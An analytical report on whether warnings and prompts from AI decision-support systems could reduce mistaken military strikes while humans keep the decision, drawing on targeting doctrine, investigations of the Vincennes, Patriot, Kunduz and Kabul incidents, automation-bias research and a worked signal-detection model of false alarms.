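# Whether AI Prompts Can Reduce Human Error in Military Targeting While the Human Still Decides

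## How a strike decision is made and where a prompt can enter

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, and with which weapon, in pursuit of a commander's aims. In the United States, which publishes much of its procedure, a planned strike involves intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, military lawyers and a commander. They increasingly use decision-support systems, software that gathers, analyses or ranks information for a human decision-maker. The simplest systems apply a fixed rule, such as a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always return the same answer for the same input. Systems built on machine learning derive their rules from examples. Arthur Holland Michel explains in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, that it may be unclear why such a system produced a given output.

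Speed is a large part of AI's appeal to armed forces. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) proposes also using it to warn people when they may be about to hit the wrong thing. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, an American research organisation that has studied about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. They wrote that they saw no military seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

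Such a warning is one kind of prompt. In this report, a prompt is any message from a decision-support system meant to affect a pending decision, not the text people type into a chatbot. No public study has yet measured whether prompts reduce mistaken strikes in combat, so the case for them rests on indirect evidence. That evidence is hard to interpret without knowing how people make strike decisions.

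### A planned strike

Suppose an analyst proposes a warehouse as a target, believing that it stores enemy weapons. But the weapons are long gone, a clinic moved in last year, and nobody on the targeting staff has noticed.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American manual for joint operations, staff first open an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal material about the site. Regional commands keep databases of targets for possible wars, so a folder can be years old by the time it is needed. The obvious error at this stage is outdated information, which everyone who works on the strike later may then rely on. A prompt at the top of the folder, such as "this imagery is four years old", might alert them to it.

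The commander can then ask intelligence agencies to confirm what the place is for, an optional step known as vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting everything would strain the agencies. The agencies' answer does not limit the commander's authority to attack. The weak point is choosing which targets to vet, because somebody has to judge that a target is easy to mistake before the agencies, who are best placed to notice the mistake, have looked at it. An ordinary-looking warehouse may not seem to qualify. A prompt could state that no agency has vetted the site, or that a public register lists a clinic at the address.

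Staff also consult the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, embassies and other places protected by international law or the force's own rules. The error here is to assume that a place missing from the list is unprotected. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from Palantir, a contractor that also works on Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system. The tool requires operators to search data sources covering a chosen radius around the target. These always include the no-strike list, and the customer picks the others. Because the list can be out of date, the company suggests adding phone-location data or recent photographs from aid groups. An optional AI feature marks possible civilians in the data, and users confirm or reject what it finds. Palantir gave this account of its own product at a trade show and provided no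 test results.

Specialists then estimate the likely harm to civilians. They qualify in five days, including twelve hours of practical exercises, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus (2026). Their estimate describes the scene at one moment, and Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard tool for noticing later changes. They cite families who hid in buildings during heavy fighting, where forces believed no civilians remained. They suggest software that compares the image behind the estimate with the latest one and flags differences, such as extra vehicles beside a building. CNA's 2023 briefing *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* gives "I didn't know there were people there!" as the common reaction after strikes on buildings that such a warning might prevent.

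Military lawyers advise at several points. The target has to comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force). The damage estimate informs the judgement of whether civilian harm would be out of proportion to the military gain. A lawyer can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the facts come from a folder that other people filled. A question such as "What evidence from the past year shows military use of this building?" might expose a gap in that folder.

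The commander then approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets. By now staff have condensed each folder into a short brief, which can leave out a doubt that one analyst recorded. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding by casualty numbers alone. Strikes that raise concerns above a set threshold go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs also want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns when much time has passed since validation, the formal check against law and guidance. A prompt could give the commander a similar reminder, such as "validated fourteen months ago; one reviewer recorded a doubt".

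Finally, the crew confirms the target's location and identity and attacks. People fixate at this stage. Lewis and Ilachinski report that drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which narrows their view when somebody may be walking into the target area. An infrared sensor can also hide the colour of a red cross on a roof. Software could raise an alert when a person enters the area or when it detects a protective symbol, and Australia's armed forces have found symbol detection useful in field experiments. A detected symbol is a reason to look again, but it doesn't prove that the site is protected, since a site can lose its protection and an enemy can misuse the symbol.

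### An urgent strike

David Deptula, a retired American general, recalled to Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015, planners of the air campaign against Islamic State in Syria told him this process could take more than 45 days to approve a target.

Many targets can be struck only for a short time. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, where there is time to include the target in a plan, from dynamic targeting, where the target is identified too late for that. Either kind of target can be mobile, like a vehicle, or fixed, like a building.

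Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor picks up something of interest. The crew or its supporting analysts establish what and where it is, then keep it in view. At the fourth step, staff check the target against the law and the commander's guidance, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The crew attacks, and somebody makes a first assessment of the result. The checks are nominally the same as in a planned strike, but several can run in parallel, and a single armed aircraft with good sensors may carry out the whole sequence after a much shorter approval. This is possible because commanders state in advance which targets matter and how much risk they will accept. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow that a commander in a major war may accept more risk to civilians to hit a weapon of mass destruction quickly.

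Two errors are characteristic of this kind of strike. The first is a swap, in which a drone follows the car of a correctly identified fighter into traffic and comes out following a different car. Crews who know they have lost the track should identify the target again, but they may not notice the swap. CNA proposes software that would flag that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew started with. The second error is misreading behaviour. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and took them for bombers laying a mine. The crew didn't have to attack immediately, so they moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children. Lewis and Ilachinski think software might be able to trigger such a pause when certain risk factors are present.

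But a pause takes time, and much of the software is meant to save time. In June 2025, an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool intended to give dynamic targeting teams real-time recommendations and speed up parts of the six steps. By some estimates cited in the ICRC study, work that took hours could take minutes, and work that took minutes could take seconds. If a crew has only four seconds left, a warning that requires a second look at the video is of little use.

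### Which mistakes a prompt can address

A wrongful strike is a strike on a person or object mistaken for a lawful target. The term refers to the factual mistake, whether or not anyone is guilty of wrongdoing. Bombing a clinic in the belief that it is a weapons store is a wrongful strike. If a warehouse does hold rockets, and the commander attacks it knowing that two people in the next house will probably die, that is foreseen civilian harm. Whether that harm is acceptable depends on a judgement of proportion, which facts about the imagery cannot settle.

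A large group of cases falls between these, in which the target was real but the attackers did not expect civilians nearby. Armed forces have misjudged how common each kind of case is. Lewis and Ilachinski write that in about half of the incidents in Afghanistan the target itself turned out to be civilian, while American commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near genuine targets. Measures based on that assumption did little to prevent misidentification, since a precision weapon does not help if it is aimed at the wrong house. Even in most of the incidents near genuine targets, nobody had foreseen the harm.

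CNA proposes four warnings. The alerts for a swapped vehicle and a protective symbol could prevent wrongful strikes. The alerts for people entering the area and for changes since the damage estimate was made mainly concern unexpected harm near a real target. None of the four addresses harm that a commander has already weighed and accepted, so a force could adopt them all and still kill many civilians.

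### The forms a prompt can take

The same doubt about the warehouse could reach the officer in quite different ways.

| Form | Example | What the officer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Status information | "Latest image of this building: four years old." | Judge whether it matters |
| Label on an image | A box around a parked truck, marked "military vehicle, 85%" | Accept or question the classification |
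| Question | "What recent evidence shows military use?" | Find an answer |
| Recommendation | "Strike tonight" or "Remove from the list" | Agree or refuse |
| Forced pause | The approval button stays locked until a second analyst has looked | Decide, but later |
| Caution-only warning | "Possible clinic at this address. Check before approval." | Make the check and weigh the result |

These forms overlap; for instance, a forced pause can come with a question. A "caution-only" message may contain a request for a pause or a further check, but never a proposal to strike. Status information has no such limit. A message such as "Match with known weapons store: 97%" formally leaves the choice open but strongly encourages an attack.

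Labels are a difficult case because they look like descriptions but contain a judgement. The ICRC contrasts a system that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that predicts, at 85% confidence, that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and proposes long-range artillery as the best response. It urges particular caution about the second kind. But an officer who accepts the classification alone has already accepted most of the basis for the recommendation.

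### How people respond to advice

Whether any of these messages helps depends on how people treat advice from machines, and they can go wrong in opposite directions.

Automation bias has two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a system's wrong advice, as when software labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher and the analyst approves the strike although the video shows hay. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, as when a search around a warehouse returns nothing and the officer treats that as clearance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found both kinds of error where decision aids are imperfect. It also found that complacency, the related habit of checking a machine too little when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does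 not cure it. Caution-only warnings cannot propose a wrongful strike, but people may still come to rely on them and stop looking for what the software misses.

Algorithm aversion is the reverse. People reject a system's advice when it is right, or trust it less than equally good advice from a human. For example, the software correctly flags that the drone is following a different car, and the crew carries on, though they would have checked if a colleague had told them.

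Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and credit evidence that fits what one already believes, occurs even without software. An officer convinced that a warehouse holds weapons may mistake crates of medicine for ammunition and patients at the door for guards. Targeting encourages this bias because analysts collect much more information about the enemy than about civilian life. CNA links that imbalance to the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

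The biases also interact. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that a system's outputs may affect both automation bias and confirmation bias, especially under stress. The ICRC adds that people are most likely to over-rely on a machine when its output fits their expectations. If that holds in targeting, an officer will give little scrutiny to a label that fits their view but resist a warning that contradicts it, including the warning that could have saved the clinic.

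### Fewer errors, and whose decision

To test whether a prompt reduces error, one would compare the number of wrongful strikes with and without it, including any that the prompt itself causes, and weigh any reduction against the number of false alarms, which are warnings about targets that are in fact lawful and correctly identified. Whether the person still decides is a separate question. If recommendations were so accurate that officers stopped examining the evidence, mistaken strikes might fall, but officers would only be formally approving decisions that the system had in effect already made, which is known as displacement. A prompt that only states the age of an image leaves the officer fully in charge but may have no effect on errors.

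Makers of these systems tend to treat the second question as settled. A Palantir engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the company's tools only inform trained officers, and that targeting is "fundamentally a decision that a human should make". *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) disputes the wider assumption that such systems augment human decisions without influencing them. Holland Michel's study for the ICRC suggests one way the influence could work. When software combines several analyses that each once involved a person, the user may be left to judge only whether to rely on the system. In the planned strike on the warehouse, half a dozen groups of people had a chance to notice the clinic. If one output replaces most of those groups, the officer at the screen has fewer colleagues who might disagree with it.

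## What investigations of mistaken attacks show about human error

Military investigators have used radar recordings, flight data and testimony to reconstruct a few mistaken attacks almost second by second. Their findings make it possible to work out what information a prompt would have had to contain, and how early the people involved would have needed it. This varies by case, because some crews disregarded correct information and others trusted incorrect information.

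### USS Vincennes: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists mostly of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, which drew on the ship's data tapes.

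The crew believed that they were tracking an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis, the ship's combat system, could not recognise types of aircraft, so the crew made that identification themselves. Aircraft reply to radio queries with codes, under a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). One operator briefly saw a military code that intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the track on the large shared screen. Aegis itself recorded only the airliner's real code, of a kind that both civilian and military aircraft use. Fogarty's explanation for the military code was that the operator had selected the airliner on the console, but the query stayed aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered.

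The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles struck, and Captain Will Rogers received correct altitudes until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the crew member who coordinated tactical information began reporting, and eventually yelling, that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The coordinator's console would have shown the plane climbing, and so would the console of Rogers's chief adviser on air defence, who passed the report on without checking. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of one story unconsciously distorts information that doesn't fit it.

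Plenty of other evidence pointed to an airliner. The aircraft was inside a commercial corridor 20 miles wide, but the large screen showed the corridor as a single line and the aircraft was more than three miles off the centre. The crew had a timetable that listed the flight, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, some of the crew took the aircraft for a civilian flight and the captain judged it was no threat. Aboard the Vincennes, roughly two minutes before Rogers decided to fire, somebody who had noticed the slow climb jumped up and told him it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

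So Rogers had already received a correct warning from a colleague, and it made no difference. A more specific prompt might have contradicted the false report directly: "Climbing through 12,000 feet. No military code on this track." It would have had to appear on the large screen, where Rogers was watching the gunboats, because he did not normally use his own text display. But the large screen could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to it, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested the words "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty also wanted the Navy to look into making the IFF query follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected.

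The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether knowing the correct altitude would have changed the decision to fire. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe found it unlikely that altitude alone would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still flying towards the ship without answering warnings and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. He added that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated it as "unidentified assumed hostile". This is a good objection to a prompt that reports a single fact, but a weaker one to a prompt that combines the climb, the code and the corridor, which together are consistent with an ordinary departure. The Navy later tested displays of this sort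 on crews, in a research programme that grew out of the disaster.

### Patriot: a wrong classification, trusted

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. A Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

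This crew correctly read a display that was wrong. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met those criteria. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF query, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

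The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that such training suits a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

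A useful prompt would have shown how little evidence supported the classification: "Based on flight path. Second IFF check unavailable: codes not loaded." A forced pause might also have worked, but it could have been fatal if the missile had been real.

The second shootdown shows how a forced pause can fail. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was shot down, he writes, commanders kept launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before the system could fire. On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to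 find, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. The system lacked a prompt about its own settings, such as "Automatic mode is on. Making this launcher ready will fire it."

According to a press account of Central Command's findings, reposted by the AI Incident Database, the operators instead mistook the jet itself for a missile, and a second battery made the same error seconds after the first. The two batteries' reports seemed to corroborate each other, which made everyone more confident. A prompt with the words "confirmed by two batteries" would have made matters worse.

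The same prompt design could not have prevented both the Vincennes and the Patriot errors. Software that repeated its own data whenever a crew seemed about to fire might have corrected the Vincennes crew's false belief that the aircraft was descending, but it would have repeated "anti-radiation missile" to a Patriot crew that already believed it. A general warning to distrust the computer would have helped the Patriot crew but given the Vincennes crew another reason to rely on shouted reports. A prompt that states what an identification is based on, and whether any independent evidence supports it, could help in both cases. That is much harder to build, because the independent evidence has to exist and arrive in time.

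The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful because he thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then intervening well, and that it is often unreasonable to ask them to do so reliably. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

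### Kunduz and Kabul: the wrong building and the wrong car

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a government building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. According to the military's findings, which General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, presented that November, the gunship had taken off early, without the no-strike list. After a missile threat forced it to move further away, its targeting system pointed the crew to an empty field when they entered the correct coordinates. They then searched by eye for a building that matched the description they had been given, and chose the hospital.

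When the aircraft moved back, the system pointed to the right building. The crew stayed with the building they had chosen, even though they had seen no hostile activity there. Their distrust of the system was understandable because it had just been wrong, but they continued to distrust it after it was right again.

About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. Of these cases, Kunduz is the clearest example of where a prompt could have helped. Software could have compared the two sets of coordinates without machine learning and displayed "This location is a hospital on the no-strike list". Even a late alert could have saved lives, given how long the attack lasted. The alert would have had to appear at headquarters, because the gunship had no list on board and its data links had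 failed.

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. American forces had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, a common car in Kabul. They followed one for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing another attack, and mistook containers of water for explosives. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. The missile strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

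Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication failures. The drone's video was accurate, but the behaviour it showed could have been that of an attacker or an aid worker. It also showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

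Lewis and Ilachinski tested their proposals for AI warnings against this strike and concluded that several might have helped avert the harm. An alert about people entering the area might have drawn attention to the child. But the strike team would still have believed that Ahmadi was a bomber, and might have just waited for the area to clear. A question such as "What has this driver done today that an aid worker would not do?" could have addressed that belief. Said similarly recommended giving a person on the strike team the job of challenging its conclusions.

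### Patterns across many incidents

These cases are famous partly because they are extreme, so CNA's larger collection of incidents gives a better idea of what usually goes wrong. Misidentified targets made up about half of the Afghan incidents. Some other cases involve what Lewis and Ilachinski call misassociation, in which people attach correct information to the wrong place. In Iraq in 2003, for example, a pilot linked a report of a threat to a location that held civilians and friendly troops. The Kunduz crew similarly matched the description of a building to the wrong building.

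Other patterns had less to do with what people saw. At checkpoints and around convoys in Iraq, where American forces caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005, soldiers tended to fire at apparent threats from much further away than self-defence required. In Afghanistan, some air strikes began in defence of troops under fire and continued after the danger had passed. A prompt for such a case would need information from the ground, such as "the unit that called for help is no longer under fire", and none of CNA's four proposed warnings provides that.

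Two of the attacks fit a third pattern, in which aircraft attacked a target again because the first strike seemed to have failed, and hit people who had come to help the wounded. The estimate of civilian harm for the second strike was inadequate. Software could check for new arrivals by flagging them directly or by comparing the current scene with the image used for the estimate.

However, the improvements that CNA reports came from new orders and procedures. After commanders changed the rules for air strikes and checkpoints in Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, and the rate per operation also fell where it could be measured. In January 2011 CNA alerted headquarters that the rates for several types of operation were rising again. Headquarters changed its operations, and the rates fell. These are before-and-after comparisons in a changing war, made by an organisation that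 had advised on the changes, so they cannot prove that the changes reduced harm. But they suggest that any new prompt should be compared with a clearer order, which may be cheaper.

### What people assume about a stranger

On the Vincennes, an operator following procedure marked the unknown aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14. Five experiments with 2,204 people suggest that civilians make a similar assumption without such a procedure. In *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024), Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked participants whether a pilot should bomb a farmhouse to kill an Islamic State member who made chemical weapons if the bomb would also kill a second person inside.

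In the first experiment, 464 American adults each read one of seven descriptions of the second person. The bombing was endorsed by 77.9% of participants when this person was another Islamic State soldier, 24.2% when it was an innocent civilian farmer, and 58.5% when they learned nothing about the person. Participants also rated the unidentified person as more deserving of death than the identified civilians, including a farmer who profited from the war. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment in 2020, and in another experiment about a fictional war. British participants were less willing to bomb than Americans, which the researchers attribute to weaker support for "total war", the view that enemy civilians are legitimate targets.

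The participants were members of the public answering a survey. They had no military training, and no lives were at stake. The scenario also concerned a bystander near a real target, not a mistaken target. Still, the result is relevant to how prompts are worded. Many readers could take a neutral-sounding message such as "second person: identity unknown" to mean "probably an enemy", even though its designer may expect it to encourage caution. "No evidence that this person is a fighter" describes the same lack of knowledge but might have a different effect. The researchers did not test such wordings on people who make strike decisions.

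### Hindsight, missing records and errors caught in time

Every prompt suggested above has the benefit of hindsight. An investigator knows which fact mattered, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. Software that warned about every doubtful detail would have buried the important warning among many useless ones. In the F/A-18 inquiry, the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to abort the engagement, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort it. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

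Experience can also mislead a crew. In the month before the Vincennes disaster, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to commercial aircraft. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in one week that July. Few of the aircraft that crews had found suspicious enough to challenge were civilian, even though most aircraft in the area were.

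The records have gaps too. The Vincennes tapes preserved the radar data but not what the captain and his senior advisers had on their consoles, and Fogarty never obtained the airliner's flight recorder from Iran. Testimony was a poor substitute, as several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached only while falling after the missiles had hit it. The armed forces whose conduct was in question also ran most of these inquiries, and different inquiries could disagree about causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the Tornado's misidentification on its failed IFF. The British inquiry listed that failure as one of eight contributing factors, several of them on the Patriot side.

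The most serious gap is that nobody has counted the errors that people caught in time. The remark about a possible commercial aircraft did not stop the Vincennes from firing, but similar remarks may have stopped other attacks without leading to an inquiry. Without those cases, one cannot tell how often people correct such mistakes unaided, or how much a prompt would help. Uncounted near misses can also lead to false confidence. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War of Patriot crews nearly shooting down friendly aircraft. No such shootdown followed, and the Army came out of the war trusting the automatic mode more, then cut the training and experience of its crews.

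## When a prompt should help: a model with numbers

A small model can show what the benefit of a prompt depends on, even without a count of near misses. The figures in its running example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any real armed force.

### The condition for a benefit

Suppose that software checks every proposed target and can only issue cautions. A reviewer then approves or rejects each target. Some of the targets are wrong, like the warehouse that is now a clinic. Four quantities matter:

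- *b* is the share of wrong targets that the reviewer stops without any prompts.
- *s* is the share of wrong targets that the software flags.
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong target with a flag.
- *u* is the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong target without a flag, once the prompts are in use.

With prompts, the reviewer stops a share *sf* of the wrong targets after a flag and a share (1 − *s*)*u* without one. The prompts reduce wrongful strikes only if

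*sf* + (1 − *s*)*u* > *b*.

In this example, a list of 1,000 proposed targets includes 20 that are wrong. Without prompts, the reviewer stops half of the 20, so *b* is 0.5 and there are 10 wrongful strikes. The table compares this with three possible results of using prompts. The fractions are averages over many such lists.

| Case | *s* | *f* | *u* | Wrong targets stopped | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
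| No prompts | – | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| Prompts work as intended | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| Alert fatigue and complacency | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Software and reviewer share stale data | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 7.6 | 12.4 |

When the prompts work as intended, the software flags 16 of the 20 wrong targets. The reviewer stops 14.4 of those and two of the other four. With alert fatigue, the software flags the same 16, but the reviewer has seen so many pointless warnings that barely more than half of the justified ones have any effect. The reviewer also treats the absence of a flag as clearance and stops only one of the other four. In this case, even good software makes the result slightly worse than having none.

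If the reviewer examines unflagged targets as carefully and successfully as before, *u* equals *b*, and the prompts help whenever *f* is higher than *b*, even if the software flags very few wrong targets. If *u* falls, the prompts help only if the gain on flagged targets outweighs the loss on unflagged ones. Rearranging the inequality shows that *s*, the share of wrong targets that the software flags, must then exceed (*b* − *u*)/(*f* − *u*). With *u* at 0.25 and *f* at 0.9, that is about 38%. With *f* at 0.55, it is 83%, which is why flagging 80% was not quite enough.

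### How people respond to flags and to silence

The left-hand side of the inequality matches an established formula. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a 1985 model in which a person demands less evidence after an alarm and more after silence. In the paper's experiments, volunteers judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The volunteers adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and they were much less accurate than the best combination of their judgements and the aid's would have been. In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed how strong its evidence was, but this made no difference. Adding "85% confidence" to a warning may therefore not improve *f* much.

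Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), use "compliance" for how people respond when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for how they respond when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, which lowers *f*. An alarm that rarely misses anything increases reliance, so people spend less time looking at the raw data, which can lower *u*. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people monitoring automation detected fewer errors than people working manually, even when the automation was unreliable.

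Over several years *u* could fall further because staff lose practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much checking skill to pay for. In one example, an organisation with a very good automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for an organisation with a weaker one. But the first organisation stops routine practice, so when the checker fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at the second. These figures are illustrative, like those in the targeting example, but the same loss of skill could plausibly occur in an army that buys good warning software and then cuts its analysts' training.

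One reason to expect prompts to help is that *b* may be low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on armoured-vehicle crews and similar teams, concludes that people are badly suited to watching for infrequent signals. A reviewer who has approved 49 valid targets in a row may not be very alert for the fiftieth.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Suppose the software also flags 10% of the 980 valid targets. It then produces 98 false alarms alongside its 16 correct flags. Only about 14% of the flags are right, even though the software catches four in five wrong targets and flags only one in ten valid ones.

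This follows from the base rate, the share of proposed targets that are wrong. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the detector is sensitive and seldom gives a false alarm. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) add in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that most warnings can be false even if a very sensitive detector warns only on strong evidence.

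No public source gives the base rate for military targets. CNA found that the target was civilian in about half of the Afghan incidents, but that is a share of harmful incidents, not of all proposed targets. The rate may be well below the 2% in the example. In 1999 the United States and its allies struck many hundreds of targets in Yugoslavia over 78 days, according to CIA director George Tenet's statement to Congress, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, testified that the embassy was the only case he knew of in which planners had placed a legitimate target in the wrong building. His testimony covers one type of error in one campaign, and officials had an interest in stressing how rare it was. But if only two targets in 1,000 were wrong, the same software would produce about 100 false alarms for every one or two correct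 flags.

The designer can reduce false alarms by raising the warning threshold, but then the software misses more wrong targets. Signal detection theory explains why. The software in effect gives each target a score for how suspicious it looks. Wrong targets tend to score higher, but the scores overlap, since a real weapons store can have patients' cars outside and a clinic can have army trucks. Any threshold will therefore put some targets on the wrong side. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast X-rays. A strict threshold might find 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of 100 healthy women. A more lenient one would find 95 but wrongly flag 50.

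The targeting example works the same way if the scores follow the standard bell curves. Software of the same quality could flag 19 of the 20 wrong targets, but it would also flag about 310 valid ones, so only 6% of its flags would be right. A stricter threshold could reduce the false alarms to about 17, but the software would then flag only 10 of the 20 wrong targets.

Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold:

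*S* = (valid targets ÷ wrong targets) × (stakes for a valid target ÷ stakes for a wrong target).

A flag is worthwhile when the evidence is at least *S* times more likely to come from a wrong target than from a valid one. The "stakes" for each sort of target are the benefit of handling it correctly plus the harm of handling it incorrectly. With 980 valid targets and 20 wrong ones, the first ratio is 49. If the stakes were equal, the software should flag a target only if the evidence was at least 49 times more likely to come from a wrong one. If a commander considers the stakes 100 times higher for a wrong target, because a mistake there kills patients while a needless check takes half an hour, *S* drops to about 0.5, and the software should flag a target even on weak evidence. The figure of 100 is a judgement about the value of lives and military advantage that engineers cannot derive from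 data, so it should come from commanders and not from the default settings of a contractor's product.

This formula treats the flag as the final decision, but here a person has to act on it. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed that the best threshold for an alarm alone is generally not the best for the alarm and its operator together, and that designers should take the operator's workload into account. In the example, lowering the threshold raises *s* from 0.8 to 0.95. But if the extra 200 or so false alarms reduce *f* from 0.9 to below about 0.84, more wrong targets will get through than before, even if *u* stays at 0.5.

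False alarms don't always do this much damage. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer with a joystick while watching for collisions on a second display, with an alert that was right 75% of the time. When they lowered the threshold so that the alert made four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and steered better than with equal numbers of false alarms and misses. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. But the pilots' situation was much easier than a targeting officer's. More than half of the aircraft they saw were on a conflicting course, and even with the lower threshold, 42 of 58 simple on-off alerts were correct. In the targeting example, six flags in seven are false. Trials in hospitals, where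 most warnings are also unnecessary, are a closer comparison for alert fatigue.

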